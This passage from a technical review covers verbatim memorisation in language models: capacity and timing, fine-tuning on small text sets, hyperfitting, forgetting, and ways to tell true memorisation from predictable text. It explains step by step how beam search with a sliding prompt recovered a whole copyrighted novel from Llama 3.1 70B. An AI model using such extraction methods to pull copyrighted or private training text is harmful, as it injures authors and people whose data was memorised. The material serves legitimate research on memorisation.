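As the data take up more of the model's capacity, the exponential term in the formula dominates and training slows sharply. Basareh and colleagues also saw this slowdown when a model was close to the smallest size that could learn the facts. The formula explains why larger models memorise the same data faster, since the data take up a smaller share of their capacity.

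Song and Ye's results also suggest that models can start to generalise before they run out of capacity to memorise. On arithmetic with remainders, some of their smaller models generalised without any delay, even though they had more than enough capacity to memorise the training examples. These models learned the arithmetic faster than they memorised an equivalent set of random answers.

#### Real language

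Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, tested the timing on real language with text8, a collection of text from Wikipedia. Favero trained a masked diffusion model with 165 million parameters, which learns to fill in hidden characters instead of writing from left to right, on 64 to 1,024 texts of 256 characters each. At regular intervals the model generated 1,024 samples, and Favero counted the share of characters in each sample that matched the closest training text.

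The loss on unseen text fell at first, then rose suddenly when the model began to produce exact or nearly exact copies of its training texts. The number of steps before copying began grew in proportion to the number of texts. Even the largest set would have filled only about 0.2% of the model's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter, so lack of capacity was not the reason the model generalised.

Measuring the share of matching characters is a looser test than requiring an exact copy. Two unrelated English texts match at some positions by chance, because both are full of spaces and common letters. The e^(−S) calculation also doesn't apply directly, because it assumes that a model writes from left to right.

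| Study | Data | Language or artificial | Time to memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GPT | 36-bit strings with a rule | Artificial | Steps grow as N^0.97 |
| Wang and colleagues, diffusion | 36-bit strings with a rule | Artificial | Steps grow as N^1.14 |
| Song and Ye | Random one-token answers | Artificial | Epochs grow exponentially with f |
| Favero | Wikipedia text, by character | Language | Steps grow in proportion to N |

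The switch from generalising to memorising is easier to see in Favero's image experiments. Favero trained two diffusion models on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity photographs and had both generate pictures from the same random noise. Early in training, the two models produced almost identical new faces. Later, their pictures became less alike, and each model's output became more similar to its own training photographs.

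*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) notes that image models easily memorise very small training sets, and that the difficulty lies in finding a set large enough to give good new images but small enough for memorisation to appear within a practical training run. In *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026), models trained on small sets of images could restore a training image with 95% of its tokens hidden, and the share of memorised images among those generated rose as the training set shrank.

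Researchers disagree about what determines when memorisation begins. Wang and colleagues attribute the timing to the number of updates per training example. Favero found in a small network that batch size made no difference to when memorisation began, and concludes that the number of steps matters, regardless of how often each example is used. Wang and colleagues' main results fit either explanation because they trained their diffusion models with a fixed batch size of 256. When a model trains on one short text and uses all of it at every step, each step is also one update per example, so the two explanations make the same prediction.

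## Experiments: fine-tuning an already trained model on a small set of texts

A model trained on a large corpus has already learned the language, so fine-tuning it on one text only has to teach it what sets that text apart from other writing in the same language.

### How much is left to learn

Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 13.1 on 300 passages of fiction, news and encyclopedia text used in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*. Perplexity is e raised to the mean loss, so the mean loss was 2.57 per token, compared with 10.8 for a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens. Raschka's network, which started from random weights, took six or seven epochs on "The Verdict" to reach a training loss that low.

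A loss of 2.57 nats is 3.7 bits per token, so a 1,000-token text leaves about 3,700 bits for the model to store, compared with 15,600 if it guessed uniformly over its vocabulary. Those bits are spread unevenly, because the end of a split word is often nearly certain before fine-tuning starts, while a name or a date can be completely unexpected.

The model still can't reproduce an unfamiliar text word for word. With a mean loss of 2.57, it would write a given 100-token passage about once in 10¹¹² samples.

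Having fewer bits to store is only part of the advantage. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, resumed the training of two Pythia models from copies saved after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps. They trained on the usual data but inserted new 256-token texts from the internet at fixed intervals. They also made a shuffled version of each text, with the same tokens in random order.

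The later copies memorised longer stretches of the inserted texts, and the larger model memorised more than the smaller one after half as many repetitions. The later copies also memorised the shuffled texts better, even though knowing English word order doesn't help with those. Prior training therefore seems to improve a model's general ability to store a string of tokens, as well as its ability to predict ordinary text.

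One likely reason is that a trained model already represents different prefixes differently, while a network with random weights has to learn to do so first.

### What one exposure does

In 2023 many people who fine-tuned language models noticed an odd loss curve. Howard and Whitaker (2023) describe it in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, using a model they trained for three epochs on multiple-choice science questions. The loss fell from 0.8 to 0.5 at the end of the first epoch and to under 0.2 at the end of the second. It hardly changed within the second and third epochs.

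They suspected a bug, but people using other software reported the same step-like drops in loss. They settled on the explanation that the model remembered questions after seeing them once. When the second epoch begins, the model has already seen every question exactly once, so the loss drops immediately and then stays level.

A further run supported this. Howard and Whitaker kept the questions in the same order for two epochs, raising the learning rate at the start of each epoch and then gradually lowering it. In the second epoch, the loss fell sharply when the model reached questions it had first been trained on at a high learning rate. The loss rose again towards the end, on questions first used when the learning rate was too low for the model to learn much from them. A bug would be unlikely to make the second epoch's loss follow the first epoch's learning rate in this way.

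These curves show that one exposure leaves a trace, but the trace can be very small. The model only had to pick one of five answers, and storing the right one takes at most 2.3 bits. A drop in loss from 0.8 to 0.5 is about 0.4 bits per question. At Llama's starting loss, a 256-token text has about 950 bits left to store.

Huang and colleagues put a new text into a single batch and trained Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for 200 steps. Every ten steps, they used prompts of 8 to 64 tokens from all over the text to find the longest stretch that greedy decoding would reproduce. The best result was an average of about 12 tokens, from the larger model with 128 sequences in the batch. For shuffled text, the result was about 5 tokens regardless of model or batch size.

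The model would probably have predicted some of those 12 tokens correctly without the exposure. A model that predicts half of all tokens correctly from general knowledge would get about seven in a row right by chance somewhere in a 256-token text.

Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, probably because the optimiser carries part of each gradient over into later steps. The recalled text also got shorter as the batch grew. In a batch of 128 sequences, one text supplies less than a hundredth of the gradient. In fine-tuning on a single text, the whole gradient comes from that text, so one step should have a stronger effect on recall than it did here.

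A model fine-tuned on a larger set of texts can usually recite little of it after one pass. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B for one epoch on a million sequences of 128 tokens. They prompted it with the first 50 tokens of each sequence and checked whether greedy decoding gave the next 50 exactly, leaving out sequences that the model could already complete before fine-tuning. The model reproduced 0.015% of the sequences from web pages and 4.6% of those from the emails of the energy company Enron.

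Memorised sequences generally shared far more wording with the rest of the fine-tuning data than other sequences that were equally easy for the model to learn. Emails repeat headers, disclaimers and forwarded messages, so the model had trained on much of the wording many times. The higher rates therefore don't show that the model learned those sequences from a single exposure.

### Several passes over invented documents

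*FictionalQA* fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on documents about invented events, which the models can't have read about before. GPT-4o wrote 15 documents about each of 100 events, in styles such as news reports, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. These documents made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, and the rest was ordinary web text.

Each step used 128 sequences, about six of which were invented. In the main setting, the researchers held out one document of each style for every event, which left 1,000 invented documents for training. One pass through them therefore took roughly 156 steps.

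The strongest models reproduced the last 50 tokens of every training document, but only well after the first 500 steps (about three epochs). A model can thus memorise a text word for word even when the text makes up a small part of each batch, provided it is repeated often enough.

The loss on the held-out documents fell at first along with the training loss, then rose while the training loss continued towards zero. At first, the models were learning things that carry over to other documents, such as the style of the invented texts and the details of events that several documents share. The held-out loss fell less when the researchers picked a third of the events and held out every document about them, because the models then had no information about those events.

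Even so, some learning carried over to events the models had never read about. Fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about its training events from 31.9% to 45.3%. Its accuracy on questions about the held-out events rose almost as much, from 30.5% to 43.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from general patterns in the invented documents rather than from facts about particular events.

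The researchers also tried mixtures with 50% and 100% invented documents. They report only in a footnote that the models appeared to go straight to verbatim memorisation, with no visible period of generalisation. They dropped those settings because they wanted to study that period.

The footnote is the study's most relevant result for someone who fine-tunes on one text. When the documents make up 100% of the batch, an epoch over 1,000 of them takes only eight steps, and no ordinary text pulls the model back towards general English. Training on a single text alone is a more extreme case, because every step is a whole epoch. The size of the training set also seems to matter. When the researchers trained on 66 short fact sheets instead of full documents, the models overfitted almost at once, even when the fact sheets made up only 5% of the batch.

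### Warning signs

In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on at most 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs. They counted an example as memorised if the model, given a prompt of 12 to 20 tokens, reproduced a 20-token passage from the example exactly under greedy decoding.

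Exact recall climbed steeply in the first few epochs, often well before the loss on unseen text reached its lowest point. This seems to conflict with *FictionalQA*, where the loss on unseen text improved for a while before exact recall became common. The difference may be because a 20-token passage is easier to copy than a 50-token one, and because Slack and Al Moubayed did not mix ordinary text in with their examples.

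After each epoch, Slack and Al Moubayed also measured a looser form of overlap, the share of runs of four, five and six tokens that the model's output had in common with the true text, in any order. In the epoch before the model memorised an example, that example generally scored much higher than examples the model never memorised. The researchers turned this into a stopping rule, ending training once the average overlap passed 20%.

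| Model | Examples memorised, no safeguard | With the stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 12.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.0% | 8.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 21.8% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 25.7% | 11.6% |

The rule more than halved memorisation, but the models also did worse on their tasks, by about 7 to 9 points.

Some signs of which sequences a model will memorise are visible before fine-tuning. Borkar and colleagues measured the original model's loss on each sequence, then took one gradient step on that sequence alone and measured how far the loss fell. They discarded the step before testing the next sequence. Sequences that the model later memorised usually had a low initial loss or a loss that fell unusually far.

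The researchers trained a small classifier on these measurements and a few related ones, then used it to rank a million new sequences by risk of memorisation. For web pages and Pythia 1.4B, the top 1% of the ranking contained 95% of the sequences that the model later memorised. For chatbot conversations, it contained only 7%.

With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, removing the top 10% before fine-tuning reduced the share of memorised sequences from 0.86% to 0.01% for mathematical web pages, but only from 3.72% to 1.87% for program code. Removing a random 10% made almost no difference.

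The test of one gradient step on one sequence is as close as these studies come to fine-tuning on a single text. It shows that a model learns some texts faster than others, but not how many steps it needs to reproduce a text in full, because Borkar and colleagues never took a second step on the same text alone.

Someone who fine-tunes on one text doesn't need a proxy, because running the one-pass check after each step shows the model getting closer to an exact copy long before greedy decoding produces one. A pass-or-fail test of the output is also sensitive to small numerical differences. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reran Pythia models on passages listed as memorised. A small fraction of tokens did not match, probably because of hardware and software differences, and the paper questions whether a strict 32-token match is a robust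 definition of memorisation.

### Near-zero loss without recitation

Hyperfitting is the clearest example of a model fitting a small training set without simply reciting it. The researchers fine-tuned TinyLlama, DeepSeek 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long. They trained for 20 epochs in batches of eight (5,000 steps), with a very low learning rate to preserve the models' existing knowledge, and the training loss ended near zero.

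They then gave the models the first 32 tokens of other texts, from stories, news and Wikipedia, and had them continue by greedy decoding. Fewer than 2% of the outputs shared a run of more than 10 tokens with the training set. The next table gives the longest shared run in outputs of 96 tokens.

| Model | Average, before | Average, after | Longest of all, before | Longest of all, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
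| TinyLlama | 4.2 | 5.5 | 9 | 15 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 4.5 | 5.7 | 9 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 7 | 37 |

On average, the fine-tuned models shared only one or two more tokens with the training set than the original models, which had never trained on those passages. However, a few outputs reproduced up to 40 consecutive tokens of a training passage.

Fine-tuning also improved the outputs. Human judges compared 256-token outputs with the original author's text and rated the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's version at least as good 43% of the time, compared with 26% for the model before fine-tuning. To check that the models were not just quoting good fiction, the researchers blocked any continuation that had already matched five training tokens in a row. The score fell only slightly, to 41%.

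Llama 3.1 8B's increased confidence carried over to texts outside the training set, where the average probability of its top choice rose from 48% to 74%. In one example, a fine-tuned model gave "Manchester" a probability near zero, but once the text contained that word, it gave "United" 92.8%. Neither word occurs in the 2,000 passages, so the model must have learned the pairing in its original training.

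This confidence made the loss on unseen text much worse, because the model now gave very little probability to words outside its top predictions. Perplexity on the 300 passages rose from 13.1 to 103. The model had overfitted badly by the usual definition, but it did not recite its training data or write worse prose.

The result is consistent with the ln 2 rule for greedy decoding, because these prompts came from other texts. If the mean loss on one of the 256-token passages was below 0.0027, greedy decoding from its first token would reproduce the whole passage.

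In another experiment, the researchers trained TinyLlama on fewer and fewer passages, always for 5,000 steps, and measured the share of distinct tokens in its output. The share was still above 50% with 16 passages but far lower with eight. Human-written text scores about 74%, so reciting a passage would have kept the share high. The drop suggests that the model got stuck in loops instead of reciting its training passages. With eight passages and a batch size of eight, every step used exactly the same data, as it would with a single text.

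### Why recall depends on the prompt

The training loss is a sum over the prefixes in the training text, so two models that assign the same probabilities after those prefixes have the same loss, even if they behave differently after every other prefix. Training changes a model's predictions after other prefixes only because the same weights produce all of its predictions.

For a model that trains only its output layer, we can calculate that side effect. The network turns each prefix into a list of numbers, h. The score of a token is h multiplied by that token's weights, entry by entry, and added up. One gradient step at a training prefix adds η(1 − p)h to the weights of the correct token, where η is the learning rate and p is the probability that the token already has. At another prefix, with list h′, the score of the same token therefore changes by

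η(1 − p) × (h · h′)

where h · h′ measures how far the two lists overlap. If the network represents two prefixes in nearly the same way, training on one is almost as good as training on the other. If the lists have nothing in common, the score doesn't change.

Suppose training on the ferry sentence raises the score of "island" by 10 after "the ferry left the". The overlaps below are invented, where 1 means the lists are identical, and the calculation leaves out changes to other tokens' scores.

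| Prefix | Overlap with the training prefix | "island" before | "island" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ferry left the | 1 | 0.05 | 0.999 |
| the boat left the | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.996 |
| she poured the tea into the | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

A model fine-tuned on a short text about a boat would finish a sentence about a boat with the words of that text, but it would finish a sentence about tea much as it did before fine-tuning.

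Hyperfitting Llama 3.1 8B on fiction made its outputs overlap more with the training set when the prompt came from other fiction, but not when it came from Wikipedia. With fiction prompts, the share of outputs containing a run of more than five tokens from the training set rose from 38% to 85%. With Wikipedia prompts, it was 4% both before and after fine-tuning.

The same reasoning may explain why Raschka's small network reproduced "The Verdict" after an unrelated prompt. The network started from random weights and was trained only on that story, so it had learned no other continuations. A pretrained model already gives high probability to sensible continuations of almost any prompt, and a slight increase in the probability of the training text is not enough to displace them.

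It is hard to predict how a network will represent a reworded prompt, because even prompts close in meaning can have lists that overlap little. The models that Hsiao and Dutta trained on Wikipedia entries could no longer reproduce the entry when the opening changed only slightly, so their lists for the two wordings must have differed more than a reader would expect.

Huang and colleagues tested which words of a memorised passage depended on the prompt, which was the opening of the text. While the model was reciting, they replaced its internal state at one token of the prompt with the state from an unrelated text, and checked whether the next word changed. Some words changed, but others stayed the same wherever the researchers intervened, because the model could predict them from the words just before, as it would in ordinary text.

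A model is much less likely to recall a passage when prompted with the text after it than with the text before it. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained Llama models from the start of pre-training to fill gaps in a text, given the words on both sides. Even these models needed the words before the gap to recall a repeated book excerpt exactly.

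### A text the model never saw whole

A model can also learn to complete a text when no training example contains it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* tested this with three recent texts of about 250 tokens each: part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, a post about tokenisation and a passage from a Google blog post on a quantum chip. For each text, the researchers made 2,000 damaged copies and fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on those copies alone. They then prompted the models with the first half of the undamaged text and compared the greedy continuation with the second half. They counted more than 90% similarity as success, so a success was not always an exact copy.

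The kind of damage mattered more than the amount. One method replaced tokens at random positions with random tokens, choosing new positions for every copy. The smallest model completed the text verbatim even when half the tokens were replaced. Another method kept one unbroken chunk of the text in each copy and filled the rest with random tokens. The models mostly failed to reproduce the text with chunks of 25 tokens, and only some succeeded with chunks of 100. They usually succeeded when the case of letters was changed at random, and larger models generally did better with every method.

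Calculating the best possible predictions suggests why. When half the tokens are random, the model can still use the others to find its place in the text. At each position, half the copies have the correct token and the rest have random tokens that differ from copy to copy. No wrong token gets much probability, so the correct one ranks first even though its probability never gets much above one half. With separate chunks, a random token almost always follows a run of 25 correct ones, so a model that fits this data well learns that the text breaks off there.

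A few gradient steps could be enough, and most settings needed fewer than 1,000 of the damaged copies, or about 30 steps of 32 copies each.

How much of this the model would reproduce when sampled depends on the temperature. Suppose a model trained with half the tokens destroyed gives each correct token a probability of one half and spreads the rest evenly over 50,000 others. Sampling at temperature 1 would then get all 125 missing tokens right about once in 4 × 10³⁷ tries. At temperature 0.7, the correct token's probability rises to 0.99, and about three samples in ten would be exact. Greedy decoding, which the researchers used, would be right every time.

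## Observation: verbatim recall in large models trained on vast corpora

Llama 3.1 70B can write out *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word from a prompt of seven tokens. The novel has about 106,000 tokens, roughly twenty times as many as "The Verdict", and it made up a tiny fraction of the model's training data. In the small experiments, nobody had a model write a long text from its opening words while reading only its own output, so this result is the best available evidence that a model can do so. But Llama also trained on an enormous amount of other text, so the result is hard to apply to a model trained on one text alone.

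### A novel from its opening words

The recovery, in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, relied on beam search, a decoding method that develops several partial texts at once. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues set out its steps. For each new token, the program

1. extends every partial text with every token in the vocabulary,
2. scores each extension by the product of the probabilities of all its tokens so far,
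3. keeps the B highest-scoring extensions and discards the rest.

At the end, the program outputs the text with the highest score. If B is 1, this is greedy decoding. With a larger B, a correct token that ranks second can still end up in the output if the tokens after it are nearly certain. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.4 and the top-ranked token 0.6. If the best next token has a probability of 0.99 after the correct token and 0.5 after the other, the scores are 0.396 and 0.30, and the correct text ranks first.

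The researchers set B to 8 and started from "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first six tokens of the novel, plus a start marker. The program generated 50 tokens, added them to the prompt and repeated this until the prompt reached 3,000 tokens. From then on it dropped the oldest 50 tokens each time it added 50 new ones. The prompt therefore never held more than about 3% of the book, and after the first 60 rounds it contained only the model's own output.

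The program helped the model in one way. Llama tended to produce an end marker at the end of a chapter, and the program replaced the marker with the next chapter's heading, such as "CHAPTER THREE". A wrong chapter number could make the model repeat parts of chapters it had already written.

The output was a near-exact copy of the book, scoring 0.992 when compared word by word and 0.934 when compared sentence by sentence, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting and spelling, and the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. It continued with the right text after these errors, unlike Overfitter 1.0, whose errors seem to have ruined the rest of a chunk.

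One difference came from the training data. In the first chapter, Llama gave the character Hagrid a line that differs from the copy in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. The line matches editions printed before 2004. When a corpus contains both editions, the same prefix has two continuations, which never happens with a single text read from its start.

The recovery took nine attempts, including three for setup and debugging, and the output diverged from the book when the program generated too many tokens per round. Starting from the opening sentence of Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations", the same program reproduced the first 68%, about 10,000 words. It failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, where the model invented a story around some of the right character names and then looped back to the prompt.

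#### Why sampling the book would fail

Beam search makes no random draws, so a passage only has to score higher than the alternatives. A model that sampled the novel at temperature 1 would have to get about 2,120 passages of 50 tokens right in a row. Even with a 99% chance of getting each one right, it would produce the whole book about once in 1.8 billion tries.

Given 50 tokens from the book, the model had at least a 50% chance of generating the next 50 exactly for passages covering only 43% of the book. Passages with at least a 1% chance covered 91%. A longer prompt raises these chances, which is one reason a context of 3,000 tokens helps.

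### When a match is not evidence of memorisation

A model would not produce a 300-page novel by guesswork, but shorter matches are harder to interpret because a model can complete a predictable passage that it never saw. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues show that a test using only training text can be badly misleading. They asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model with public training data, to repeat passages that were already in the prompt. It returned 70.1% of the training passages exactly, and 70.6% of passages from Wikipedia entries that postdate its training.

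A more realistic test fails in a similar way. Some researchers count a sentence as extracted if a computer search finds a prompt that is shorter than the sentence and makes the model produce it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tried a slightly modified version of this test on Llama 2 13B. It succeeded with a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

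Their remedy is a matched comparison, which they ran on OLMo 2 32B as follows:

1. They drew 5,000 passages at random from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, which were in the training data.
2. They drew 5,000 control passages in the same way from entries dated 2024, which the model had not trained on.
3. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability of its producing the true ending, using top-k sampling with k = 40.
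4. They chose an acceptable rate of false positives, such as 0.1%, and used the control scores to set a threshold. With 5,000 controls, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score.
5. They counted a training passage as memorised only if its score was above the threshold.

Step 4 relies on ranking. If the model never trained on a passage, and the passage comes from the same population as the controls, the passage's score is equally likely to take any place among the 5,001 scores. Its chance of landing in the top five is therefore 5 in 5,001, or just under 0.1%.

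The probability needed to count as evidence of memorisation depended heavily on the ending's length. A 10-token ending needed a probability above 0.95, because many unseen endings of that length were easy to guess. A 50-token ending needed only about 0.000009. So a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a particular 50-token ending is better evidence of memorisation than a nine-in-ten chance of producing a 10-token one.

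The next table shows what happens with greedy decoding.

| Length of ending | Training passages completed exactly | False-positive rate from unseen passages | False positives as a share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

About a quarter of the apparent extractions of 10-token endings therefore reflect predictable text, though the comparison can't show which ones. The 5% for longer endings is an overestimate because it comes from a single control passage that turned out to overlap with the training data.

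When the researchers used probabilities instead of greedy decoding and subtracted the expected false positives, they found more memorisation with the longer endings (2.64% of passages) than with the shorter ones (1.06%). Both figures are for a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The method's accuracy depends on its controls. If some of them were in the training data, the threshold is too high and the test misses real memorisation. If they are less predictable than the passages under test, the threshold is too low and false positives increase. For a small network trained from scratch on one text, almost any ordinary prose would work as a control, since the network gives all other text a very low probability.

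### Memorised but out of reach

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues adapted the comparison to whole books. They paired each of four books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with a newer book by the same author, published too late for the model to have trained on it. They scored overlapping 50-token passages throughout both books, giving the model the 50 tokens that precede each passage in the book. They used the highest score in the newer book as the threshold for the older one.

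The researchers first had to remove old quotations from the newer books they used as controls. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which would have appeared elsewhere in the model's training data. After these removals, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Because neighbouring passages overlap, the researchers can't give a false-positive rate for these thresholds, though they could for Wikipedia.

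To see how much depended on passages that only just qualified, they also raised each threshold by a factor of 100,000.

| Book | Share memorised | Share above the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

The fourth book, the thriller *Killer Instinct*, had just one passage above its threshold.

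Even at the highest of these thresholds, 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of seeing a passage would take about 3 × 10²¹ samples. At a thousand samples a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 samples per passage, exact copies would cover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Counting copies with up to five edits raises this to at least 18.7%.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorised" only if it passes the matched comparison and someone could obtain it within a realistic number of attempts. Other decoding methods can reduce the number of attempts needed. The beam search of Cooper, Lemley and colleagues takes about as much computation as 20 samples, and it can often find a near-exact version of a passage that sampling would produce once in 1,000 tries.

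These probabilities are easier to compare with the small experiments when converted to losses. A 50-token passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁷ has a mean loss of about 1.24 per token. Raschka's network passed that level between the seventh and ninth epochs, when it had stored much of "The Verdict" but could not yet recite it. More training steps can get a model trained on a single text from that point to recitation, but someone prompting a finished model like Llama can only change the prompt and the decoding method.

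### Taking the passage out of the training data

A direct way to check whether a model recites a passage because it trained on it is to delete the passage from the training data and train again. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* reports this test in addition to fine-tuning tests on damaged copies. The models had roughly 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.

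They then prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and listed the documents for which greedy decoding gave the next 25 exactly. The list for the 1.6-billion-parameter model had 151,598 passages. They deleted every exact occurrence of these 50-token passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. The researchers picked some of these at random and searched the original training data for similar text. Each time, they found a near-duplicate that an exact search would miss.

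A stricter filter deleted any stretch of the data that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a listed passage. The model trained on the remaining data still reproduced about 1% of the passages. Many of these were patterns that a model can work out, such as counting in Roman numerals, and the researchers found none that required real invention.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment as one of ten experiments in a single training run of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although none had appeared in that exact form in its training data.

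Some researchers take such results to mean that a verbatim output is unreliable evidence of what a model trained on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object that a near-duplicate is training data for any practical purpose, so a model that completes the deleted passage has memorised it from the near-duplicate. The dispute is partly about the word "trained". Both sides agree that deleting one copy from a large corpus often leaves other copies behind, and that a model can produce some short endings without memorising them.

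### When recall forms during training

The developers of the Pythia models saved copies throughout training, so researchers can trace when the passages a finished model has memorised first became recoverable. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (September 2026) focuses on the one-billion-parameter version. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 under greedy decoding. They compared 32 memorised passages that occur more than five times in the training data, 32 that occur at most five times, and two control groups of 32 passages each that the model never memorised.

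The loss on the frequent memorised passages dropped below that of the controls after 256 steps. For the rare ones, this took about 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model ranked the correct token first at more than 80% of positions in the memorised passages, nearly twice the share for the controls.

Exact recall took longer. A model that ranked 80% of tokens correctly, with errors at random, would get a 32-token ending entirely right less than once in 1,000 tries. About half of the memorised passages were fully recoverable by the halfway point of training.

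The early separation of the rare passages is hard to explain as memorisation. If a passage occurs five times at random points in training, the chance that it appears in the first 1% is under 5%. Most of the rare passages should have been new to the model at step 1,000, so their lower loss then probably means they were easier to predict or near-duplicates had already appeared. The control groups don't rule this out, because they consist of passages that the model failed to learn.

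The researchers also simulated single training updates on the saved copies to see whether the rest of the training data would raise or lower the loss on each passage. For memorised passages that appeared often, updates from other data tended to raise the loss from about step 256 onwards, as did weight decay. The model kept losing these passages and needed the repetitions to restore them. Updates from other data had little effect on rare memorised passages, so the model could retain them after only a few exposures.

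Bordt and Pawelczyk also observed forgetting. The probability a model assigns to a batch of text jumps right after it trains on that batch, but much of the gain then fades. When they added benchmark test questions and their answers to the training data, four repetitions raised the finished model's score by about one percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19 points.

Forgetting is one reason large models fail to reproduce much of their training data, but it gives little reason to expect the same failure from a model trained on a single text. Such a model has no other data to overwrite what it learned. Weight decay still works against memorization, but with the usual settings it is too weak to prevent an exact copy.

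Large models may also memorise text and learn general patterns in a different order from small ones. Pythia's score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at around step 10,000, by which time much of its memorisation had already happened. In small experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Favero, the models usually learned general patterns first and copied later. Those experiments used each training text equally often, whereas a web corpus contains some passages thousands of times, and a model can memorise those while it is still learning grammar.

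### What does not carry over to one text

Outsiders can only guess how often a commercial model saw a particular text in training, whereas someone who trains a model on one text knows exactly. The books that Llama 3.1 70B memorised best are mostly famous ones, which are widely copied and quoted on the internet.

But repetition is probably not the whole explanation. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books*, passages that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce exactly at least once in 1,000 tries covered 49.1% of *The Alchemist*. The figure was 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B, which are about the same size. The researchers do not know what in Llama's training caused the difference.

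Most of the 200 books in that study had coverage below 2%, even for Llama 3.1 70B. This is weak evidence about whether a model trained on only one of those books would memorise it, because each book shared the model's capacity and training updates with trillions of other tokens. On its own, a novel of 106,000 tokens would fit into about 460,000 parameters, at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimate. The other data also helps memorisation, though, because a model that has learned English from the whole corpus has less to store about any one book.

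The prompts and passages in these studies are also far from random. Researchers chose half of the 200 books by hand, many of them because they are popular. The removal experiment began with passages that a model had already completed, and the Pythia study took its memorised passages from a list of known successes. The resulting figures therefore don't measure how likely a model is to recite a text picked at random from its training data.

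Book tests also prompt the model with a real passage from the middle of the text, and the length of that passage can change the result a great deal. For Llama 3.1 70B on Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Someone asking whether a model will reproduce its one training text would normally give it a start marker or the first few words. Among these studies, the *Harry Potter* recovery comes closest to that situation, but the researchers tried it on that book because they already knew that Llama had memorised nearly all of it.
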